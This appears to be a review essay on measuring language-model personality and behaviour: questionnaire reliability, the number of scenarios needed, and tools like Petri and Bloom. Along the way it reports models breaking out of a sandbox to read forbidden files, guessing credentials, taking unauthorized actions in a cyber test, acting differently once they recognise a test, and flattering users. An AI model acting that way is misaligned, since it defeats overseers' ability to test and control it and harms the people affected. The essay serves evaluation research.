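Reordering the questions had an effect only when the model could see its earlier questions and answers, so the effect comes from the preceding conversation. Compared with asking each question separately, keeping that conversation in view made the small models' answers much more variable and the four large models' answers steadier. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues), a study of seven models, also found that earlier conversation made answers more consistent.

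Such consistency may not reflect a stable trait, because a model may fit each new answer to those already in the conversation. Forty answers from one conversation would then be like the many subtests of a single shelter session, and their agreement may not carry over to the next conversation.

Conversation unrelated to the test can also change the scores. In four of five models playing patients, symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares models' self-ratings with observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed an assigned character. Between the 6th and 18th turns, average self-ratings moved by 0.2 points or less, while observers' ratings of the most pronounced characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the instructions described the character. An experimenter who only repeated the self-rating questionnaire would have missed this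 drop.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey answers show that a model shares the opinions of a particular culture. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked the models to reply with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 was the standard deviation between 15 countries.

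This benchmark is strict because national averages differ less than individual people do. It suits a claim that a model's answers are closer to Japan's average than to Brazil's, but it would exaggerate the problem if the question were only whether a model's opinions fall within the ordinary human range.

### The case that some models have reliable profiles

The best-known case for measuring personality in language models is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), by Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues. In an earlier version, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), they tested 18 models and reported that some gave reliable and valid scores under specific prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

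A later study, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this. It compared six models before and after such training. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire under three system prompts and three temperatures, with three runs of each combination. The further training reduced variation in the Big Five scores by 40 per cent and in the self-control scores by 45 per cent.

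*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers to the directly worded items formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Items within each group agreed closely, with reliabilities of at least .93, and scores from separate sets of runs correlated at .965 or more. So a questionnaire can rank models consistently, at least when its wording and format stay the same.

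But large models may be steady partly because their scores are extreme. Tosato and colleagues note that larger models rate themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than people usually do. A model that answers 5 whenever a statement sounds desirable has little room to vary. If most models do this, they will also be hard to tell apart, like the closely related rats described earlier.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that Serapio-García and colleagues established validity by assigning models different demographic identities in the prompt. The resulting personality scores predicted performance in a later task, so this evidence also concerns a different kind of individual, a model with an assigned identity.

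Suppose an experimenter gives half of a group of rats a tranquillizer. The treated rats may venture further in the open field, the plus-maze and the light-dark box, so the three tests will correlate across the whole group. The correlation shows that all three tests respond to the drug, but the untreated rats might not differ from one another in any lasting way. Similarly, if an operator tells one copy of a model to act shy and another to act outgoing, a questionnaire and a writing task may both reflect the instruction.

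That agreement is good evidence of consistent profiles if each combination of weights and prompt counts as an individual, but if the individual is the weights alone, it mainly shows that the model follows instructions. In the St John's College, Cambridge, announcement *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García said that models can "reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user".

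### Whether a questionnaire predicts behaviour

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models the two questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model was told that good cards added points and bad ones subtracted them, and it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it judged a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers measured sycophancy by whether the model switched to the user's opinion.

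Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For one large model, Qwen3 235B, 82 per cent of its links ran in the predicted direction.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy did not change detectably. This result is harder to reconcile with Serapio-García's, because both teams varied the character assigned in the prompt. But they used different tasks. A model could follow an instruction to be agreeable by being polite, without changing its answer to a dilemma.

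Members of the same team later argued that the Big Five had been too broad a measure, since even in people such traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about the behaviour itself, for instance whether the model intended to turn cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models on four tasks, under about 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire version.

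When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of .40 across three of the tasks. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table compares a model's behaviour after the questionnaire with its behaviour in a conversation without the questionnaire.

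| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. For sycophancy, then, the questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, much as handling a rat changes how it behaves for the next few minutes in the arena. Implicit bias was very stable, but a model gave more stereotyped answers under settings in which it stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. With all tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour across separate conversations.

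Each of these correlations compares one model with itself under different settings, so it is a within-individual correlation, like the one that hunger produced in the fish example. It can show that settings which raise a model's stated honesty also raise its measured honesty, but not whether a model that describes itself as more honest than other models really is.

Contreras compared 25 models' scores on a self-report questionnaire with human ratings of their replies. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies on the questionnaire's five traits. Across models, the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average, with a plausible range from −.07 to .18. For example, Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below the average model for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated it almost two standard deviations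 above average.

The human ratings were noisy, with reliabilities between .31 and .62. After correction for noise in both the self-ratings and the human ratings, four of the five correlations between them fell between −.18 and .26. The fifth, for verbosity, was .71, but self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

Noise therefore can't easily account for the weak agreement. However, the ratings came from a small sample of situations. Contreras wrote only four of the prompts for each trait, and a model's caution in those four may not show how cautious it is in general.

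Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. The questionnaire's responsiveness scores correlated at .53 with these ratings and at .18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had compared the questionnaire only with other models' ratings would have concluded that it measured responsiveness.

Taubenfeld and colleagues reached a similar result with many more situations. They turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All the people asked preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

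All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do. These results do not strictly conflict, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the scenarios are. The stronger evidence against the self-ratings is that they often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

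The advice may also differ from what users normally get. The models had to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because without that instruction most would list the merits of both actions.

### One trait in different scenarios

If questionnaires are a poor guide, researchers can measure behaviour directly, but must then know whether it carries over from one kind of test to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It ran each benchmark with four scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work.

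The study used generalizability theory to test whether a model's position relative to the others would hold with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The coefficient was .25, and the model-by-benchmark component accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, so a model that looked safer than the others on one benchmark could easily look less safe on another. But with only five models, the plausible range for the coefficient ran from 0 to .88, or from no consistency to a great deal. The four benchmarks may also measure separate traits that are all called "safety".

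Contreras found little agreement even between two ways of measuring the same tendency. Models rated statements about themselves in one set of items and chose among four responses to a described scenario in the other. The two sets gave unrelated rankings of the 25 models, with an average correlation of −.07. Each tendency had only five scenario items, so noise may explain part of this. Khan and colleagues tried to predict a model's position on held-back cultural dimensions from its position on a few others, and did little better than chance.

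*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) separated the sources of variation more fully. It tested eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, doing repetitive work or losing human oversight. It used five instruments, each five times. In one, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted such a choice. Two others offered points at a rising penalty and recorded when the model stopped collecting them. In the last, the model gave a rate of exchange between outcomes.

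Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 88 per cent of the lasting differences between models' preferences depended on which of the five instruments was used, and 12 per cent were common to all five instruments. Differences in the instruments' precision could not explain this. In 200 simulated studies where each model had one true set of preferences, the share that appeared to depend on the instrument averaged 28 per cent and never exceeded 44 per cent.

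A single run of a single instrument measured differences between models' preferences with a reliability of only .05. Five runs of all five instruments reached .35. Doubling the number of runs would raise that to .38, and doubling the number of instruments instead would raise it to .52.

Instruments of the same type agreed closely. The choice between two outcomes correlated at .99 with the prediction of that choice, and the two point-collecting tasks correlated at .86 with each other. But the choice task correlated with the point-collecting tasks at only .01 and −.29. A researcher who had used only the choice and prediction tasks would have reported an extremely stable set of preferences.

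The five models' average preferences correlated with one another at between .62 and .95, so there was little difference between the models to detect. The low reliabilities therefore do not mean that the models answered at random.

The results also varied by outcome. Attitudes to human oversight had a reliability of .89, while four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, showed no consistent differences between models. The .89 may partly reflect luck, since it was the highest of 15 results and the study tested only five models.

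The three excluded models may differ from the rest. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18 per cent of the scored questions and answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that could be scored. The models with the most unusual responses were excluded before the comparison, like the dogs that leave a guide-dog programme.

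## How many scenarios, and how varied, a claim about a language model needs

A researcher who calls a language model sycophantic may mean that it gives in to mistaken users more often than other models do, or that it gives in about 30 per cent of the time. Someone defending the model may claim that it almost never agrees with a user about something dangerous. Testing these claims takes different numbers of scenarios, and the last may take more than anyone can run.

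### Estimating an average rate

Suppose a model gives in to mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, averaged over all the scenarios a researcher cares about. The rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so in many scenarios the model hardly ever gives in and in a few it nearly always does. The researcher can collect 1,000 outputs and must decide how to divide them among scenarios.

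Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger pool. With *n* scenarios and *K* outputs from each, his approach gives

standard error = √[(variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / K) / n]

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. If the researcher scores each output 1 for giving in and 0 otherwise, the total variance of one output is .30 × .70, or .21. The variance between scenarios is .30², or .09, which leaves .12 for chance differences between outputs from the same scenario.

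| Scenarios | Outputs from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

A thousand outputs from one scenario measure almost perfectly how often the model gives in there, but that scenario may be one where it never gives in or one where it usually does.

For a margin of 5 points either way with 95 per cent confidence, the researcher needs about 320 scenarios, each sampled once. Sampling each scenario twice reduces the number of scenarios to about 230 but raises the number of outputs to 460. The researcher needs at least about 140 scenarios however many times each is sampled, because resampling does not remove the differences between scenarios. A researcher who does not know how much scenarios differ can plan for 385, each sampled once, which gives a margin of 5 points or better for any yes-or-no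 behaviour.

Sampling a scenario more than once makes sense when scenarios are expensive. If an expert writes each one by hand, and a new scenario costs as much as 100 more outputs, the cheapest plan is to sample each scenario about 12 times. Researchers also need at least two outputs from some scenarios to estimate how much of the variance is within scenarios.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the model's output nearly the same every time, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. A model that gives in 60 per cent of the time in some scenario would then give in every time, and one that gives in 40 per cent of the time would never give in. If the average stayed at 30 per cent, the variance between scenarios would rise from .09 to .21, and the minimum number of scenarios would rise from about 140 to 320. The average can also change, as in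 one of Miller's examples, where it rises from 67 to 75 per cent.

Less precise claims need fewer scenarios. If a model gives in in 24 of 30 randomly chosen scenarios, its true average rate of giving in is probably between 63 and 90 per cent. Thirty scenarios are therefore enough to support the claim that it gives in more often than not.

### Claiming that a behaviour almost never occurs

If a behaviour occurs at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case of it in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 per cent and 300 scenarios, that chance is about 5 per cent. A researcher who sees no case in 300 scenarios can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. When no case is seen, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 scenarios, and 0.01 per cent takes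 about 30,000.

A limit of 1 per cent may not be reassuring. If a million conversations a day resembled the test scenarios, a behaviour at that rate would occur in 10,000 of them.

The 300 scenarios have to be separate. Suppose a researcher samples 10 scenarios 30 times each and again sees no misbehaviour. If the behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, those 300 outputs amount to 10 observations, and the model might still misbehave every time in as many as 26 per cent of scenarios.

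The calculation also assumes that the researcher recognizes the behaviour when it occurs. If the judge, usually another language model, misses one case in five, the limit rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent. A judge can also flag outputs that don't show the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1 per cent of outputs and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, about 30 of every 33 flagged outputs will be false alarms, as with the dogs that failed shelter tests. The researcher therefore has to have someone read the flagged outputs before reporting that the behaviour occurs.

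The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that some behaviours are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of tests. It describes an example from an outside partner's testing. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it should not have had access to. If the true rate were one in 3,000, a partner who stopped after 300 trials would have had about a 90 per cent chance of missing the behaviour.

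One confirmed case refutes a claim that a language model never does something, so testers checking such a claim should look where they most expect the behaviour instead of sampling ordinary situations. Finding nothing in scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour is better evidence than finding nothing in the same number of mild ones. But testers can't turn that result into a rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how much more likely their scenarios were to provoke the behaviour than ordinary use is.

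### Ranking models on a trait

Claiming that one model is more sycophantic than others requires scores for all of them. Reliability depends on differences between individuals, so it is undefined for a single model. The number of scenarios needed depends on how much the models differ.

Suppose that models' true average rates of giving in have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that half of the variance between scenarios is the same for every model because some users are harder to resist. If all the models are tested on the same scenarios, this shared half doesn't affect their ranking, but the rest does because it comes from scenarios that raise one model's rate more than another's. With one output per scenario, the researcher needs 66 scenarios for a reliability of .80. If the standard deviation of the models' rates is only 3 points, the researcher needs about 730 scenarios for the same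 reliability.

Different models respond differently to the same scenario. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of voice agents, this model-by-scenario component accounted for 4 to 18 per cent of the variance in scores, with a median of 11 per cent, and was statistically significant in all 22 combinations of subject area and measure. In the invented example, it accounts for about 20 per cent of the variance, slightly above that range.

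Adding scenarios does not make up for having few models. Suppose a researcher splits the scenarios in half, scores each model on both halves, and finds a correlation of .80 between the two sets of scores. With 16 independent models, the true correlation probably lies between .50 and .93. With five, it could lie anywhere from −.28 to .99.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* illustrates this uncertainty. It estimated a reliability of .25 across safety benchmarks, based on five models. The estimate rose to .58 when the sycophancy benchmark was left out and fell to zero when the data were analysed before any exclusions. Readers could draw opposite conclusions about whether some models are generally safer than others, depending on which analysis the researchers had put first.

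Few models are independent of each other as unrelated rats are. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable ones, and each company releases several that share data, methods and sometimes weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ in their safeguards. If each company's models behave alike, sixteen models from five companies may provide little more evidence than five models would. Researchers can create more individuals by varying the system prompt, but their claim is then about prompted models.

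Comparing two named models avoids this difficulty because it involves no claim about models in general. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, which uses models as raters, lets researchers treat the models either as a random sample of possible models or as the only ones of interest. In the second case, the researcher only has to estimate a difference. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, so that whatever makes a question hard for both cancels out. In the sycophancy example, comparing two models that each give in about 30 per cent of the time would require about 510 shared scenarios for a margin of 5 points on the difference. With separate scenarios, it would require about 650 for each model.

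A judge that scores every model too harshly distorts an average rate but not a ranking, so a researcher who publishes a rate has to check the judge's scores against human scores. The same problem arises when a shelter uses a fixed pass mark.

### Defining the range and sampling from it

These calculations all assume that researchers have drawn scenarios at random from the range of situations that the claim covers, so they have to define that range before writing any scenarios. For example, a claim about sycophancy might be limited to users asking for feedback on their own writing. Without a stated range, readers have to guess whether the claim covers a patient who disputes a diagnosis or a programmer who insists that faulty code works.

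Within the range, a researcher can list the features most likely to change the behaviour and sample across them:

- **Topic.** A model that corrects mistakes in arithmetic may give in on politics.
- **Stakes.** It may flatter a poem but not a plan to stop taking insulin.
- **Role.** The system prompt may make it a tutor, a salesperson or a company's legal assistant.
- **Length.** The user may object once or keep objecting for 20 turns.
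- **Tools.** The model may only be able to talk, or it may also be able to edit files and send messages.

Five topics and two or three levels of every other feature give more than a hundred combinations. The researcher does not need many scenarios for each combination, but should choose combinations at random. If high stakes always came with long conversations, nobody could tell which of the two changed the behaviour.

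An average rate also depends on how common each kind of situation is. Suppose a model gives in to 5 per cent of mistaken users who ask about code and 50 per cent of those who want personal advice. If a researcher writes equal numbers of scenarios for each, the average is 27.5 per cent. If 80 per cent of such users ask about code and the rest want personal advice, the average is 14 per cent. A company that wants to know how often its users will encounter the behaviour should weight the scenarios by how people use its product.

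Who writes the scenarios also affects their range. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had language models write political questions to test for bias, using *Bloom*, a tool that generates behavioural tests automatically. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the baseline set of 100. The questions were largely neutral when GPT-5 wrote them or when the writer could search the web, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A researcher who uses one writer will therefore get scenarios that reflect that writer's idea of the subject. Using several writers, and some real conversations, reduces this problem.

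Scores also depend on which model plays the user. The researchers told some models to become more and more cheerful over a conversation, and asked four other models to play the user and bring this behaviour out. The instructed models scored only about one point higher than ordinary ones on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points higher with the other three.

### Why paraphrases and templates do not count as new scenarios

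A researcher can produce 1,000 prompts quickly by writing 100 scenarios and wording each one in ten ways. If rewording a prompt changes the model's behaviour no more than sampling the same prompt again would, the standard error in the sycophancy example is 3.2 points. A researcher who counted the prompts as 1,000 separate scenarios would report 1.4 points, less than half the correct figure.

The same applies to scenarios that come from one template. "An accountant at a hospital discovers fraud" and "an engineer at a shipyard discovers fraud" look different, but a model that reports the fraud in one will probably report it in the other. Suppose a researcher runs 300 scenarios, ten from each of 30 templates, and never sees the behaviour. If the behaviour depends entirely on the template, the upper limit on its rate is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

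Miller measured the size of this error on real benchmarks by comparing the usual standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages. It was only 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test, so the correction is sometimes minor. Researchers can check how much it matters for a given benchmark by calculating both standard errors.

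Another solution is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis that repeatedly draws random sets of questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together, and measures how much the result varies between sets. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small, so the true figures would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Many evaluations have no error bars at all, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for calculating them.

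Varying the scenarios within one format may still leave out an important source of error. Hung found that models' apparent preferences depend mostly on the instrument, and that five instruments with five runs each reached a reliability of only .35. Extrapolating from that result, reaching .80 would take about 37 instruments. Nobody has that many different ways to ask about a preference, so a researcher may have to limit the claim to what a model chooses when offered two options.

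### How current evaluations choose and count scenarios

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An "auditor" model acts out the situation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing any tool results, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes from a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and includes more than 170 seeds.

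Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, each a different scenario. Two auditors ran each seed once, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per model. Those scores still cover only 181 scenarios. If the auditors and judges agreed completely, treating the 1,086 scores as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4.

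Anthropic's researchers think of many possible situations, draft seeds, and discard those that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative, so the seeds are not a random sample. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and rewrite any drafts that don't work as intended. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it favours scenarios that provoke them. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds give an opportunity for each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

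Anthropic's audit for the September 2026 system card was much larger, with about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Two investigator models each explored every scenario once, for about 4,100 investigations in total. An earlier version used about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page of notes on Anthropic's method. An investigator can rewind a conversation and try again, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. The result therefore measures how the model behaves under persistent probing rather than a rate per conversation.

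Even 2,100 scenarios may include few that bear on a particular behaviour, because the judge scores every transcript on every dimension that could apply. Suppose 40 of the scenarios give a model the chance to leak a confidential document, and it does so in 20 of them. It then leaks in about 1 per cent of all the scenarios. If 400 of them gave it the chance and it still leaked half the time, that figure would be about 10 per cent. The 1 per cent figure therefore poorly describes a model that leaks half the time when it can. The estimate of one half is based on 40 scenarios, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

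Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Giving every model the same scenarios makes the comparison fairer, but the mix of scenarios can still affect the ranking. If one model is worse at resisting harmful requests from users and another is more reckless with files, which looks worse overall will depend on how many scenarios of each kind the audit contains.

The system card also lists what the audit covers poorly. Most investigations are in English, very long tasks are rare, and the investigator plays any other AI agents involved. Adding more scenarios of the same kinds would not fill these gaps.

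Bloom is a narrower tool that tests for one behaviour at a time. The tester describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes many scenarios for it, plays them out and scores each from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations and counted the behaviour as present in any conversation that scored 7 or more. In the sycophancy example, one suite of 100 independent scenarios would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Three suites together would reduce it to about 5, which is close to the target worked out earlier.

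That holds only if the scenarios are really different. Bloom has a setting for diversity, and at 0.2 a suite of 50 consists of 10 distinct scenarios in five versions each. If all five versions of a scenario elicit sycophancy equally often, the standard error in the sycophancy example is 10.7 points, compared with 6.5 for 50 distinct scenarios. A reader who sees only "50 evaluations" can't tell which kind of suite was used. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their settings with any result.

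Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were steady in scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and varied most in the scenarios in between. Repeated runs are therefore most informative in those middle scenarios, where a single run could easily either show the behaviour or miss it.

To test whether rankings survive a change of settings, researchers compared four Claude models on how much each favoured its own work when it was supposed to judge neutrally. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). W was .66 when they changed the number of example transcripts, .63 when they changed the length of the conversation, and only .38 when they changed how much the evaluator model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three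 changed considerably. A researcher could therefore defend the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but not a complete ranking.

### When a model recognizes that it is in a test

Some models behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. If many scenarios look like tests, the resulting error affects all of them, and averaging doesn't remove it, just as averaging a rat's scores doesn't remove the effect of bad sleep before every trial.

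peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in a task that offered the model an illicit shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

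If every scenario in an evaluation revealed the test as clearly as that line, 10,000 scenarios would produce a precise estimate of 7 per cent, but it would still be wrong for situations where the model suspects nothing. The line also widened the gap between the two models from 23 points to 46. The experiment covers only one task, and peralice describes it as tentative. The model may have suspected a test without the line, so 34 per cent could also be too low.

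Researchers can't solve the problem by discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could usually identify an evaluation but rarely said so. The remaining transcripts would include many in which the model had recognized the test without mentioning it.

More realistic scenarios help to some extent. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds to include more background detail and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes roughly halved how often Claude models said they were in a test, but Anthropic has no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicion. Some models also behaved better in the more realistic versions because they missed opportunities for misconduct that had become less obvious.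 A lower misconduct rate after such changes therefore has more than one possible explanation.

Researchers can at least estimate the error by running the same scenarios with and without cues that suggest a test, as peralice did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic should publish such estimates, and complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't make clear how often the model recognizes tests and gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. A company can also check records from real use for the same behaviour, though it will find only what its monitoring detects.

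### When to report results by type of scenario

An average across several types of scenario is most useful when the model behaves similarly in all of them. Suppose that in half of a researcher's scenarios users ask for facts, and the model gives in to 5 per cent of mistaken users. In the other half, users ask for feedback on their own work, and the model gives in to 55 per cent. The average is 30 per cent, which is not the rate for either type. A company building a writing coach needs to know the 55 per cent rate for feedback.

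The average is also more precise if the researcher runs equal numbers of the two types instead of leaving the proportions to chance. A margin of 5 points then takes about 230 scenarios instead of 320. With 115 scenarios of each type, the margin for the separate rates is about 4 points for facts and 9 points for feedback. If the claim concerns feedback, the researcher should use a larger share of feedback scenarios.

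Measurements of how Claude handles passwords depend greatly on the type of scenario. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks presented a model with a login screen but no password, and rewarded it for guessing one. It then built a separate test with login screens, in which all its released models tried to guess or otherwise obtain the credentials every time. Yet in a fixed set of older training environments, a classifier flagged credential misuse in fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes for every model. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. But a model that rarely encounters a login screen also has few chances to guess a password, so its average rate over ordinary tasks would be low even if it guessed at every opportunity.

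A serious behaviour can also be confined to one unusual situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 35), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. If this scenario were one of 2,100 in a broad audit, it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the average rate. The 43 runs, however, provide little evidence about how the model behaves in other situations.

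Researchers should choose the types of scenario before they see the results. Suppose a model gives in 30 per cent of the time in every type of scenario, and a researcher sorts 300 scenarios into 20 types of 15 each. By chance alone, the worst type will typically show a rate of about 50 per cent. If a type stands out only after the researcher has seen the results, the researcher can write new scenarios of that type and test the model again.
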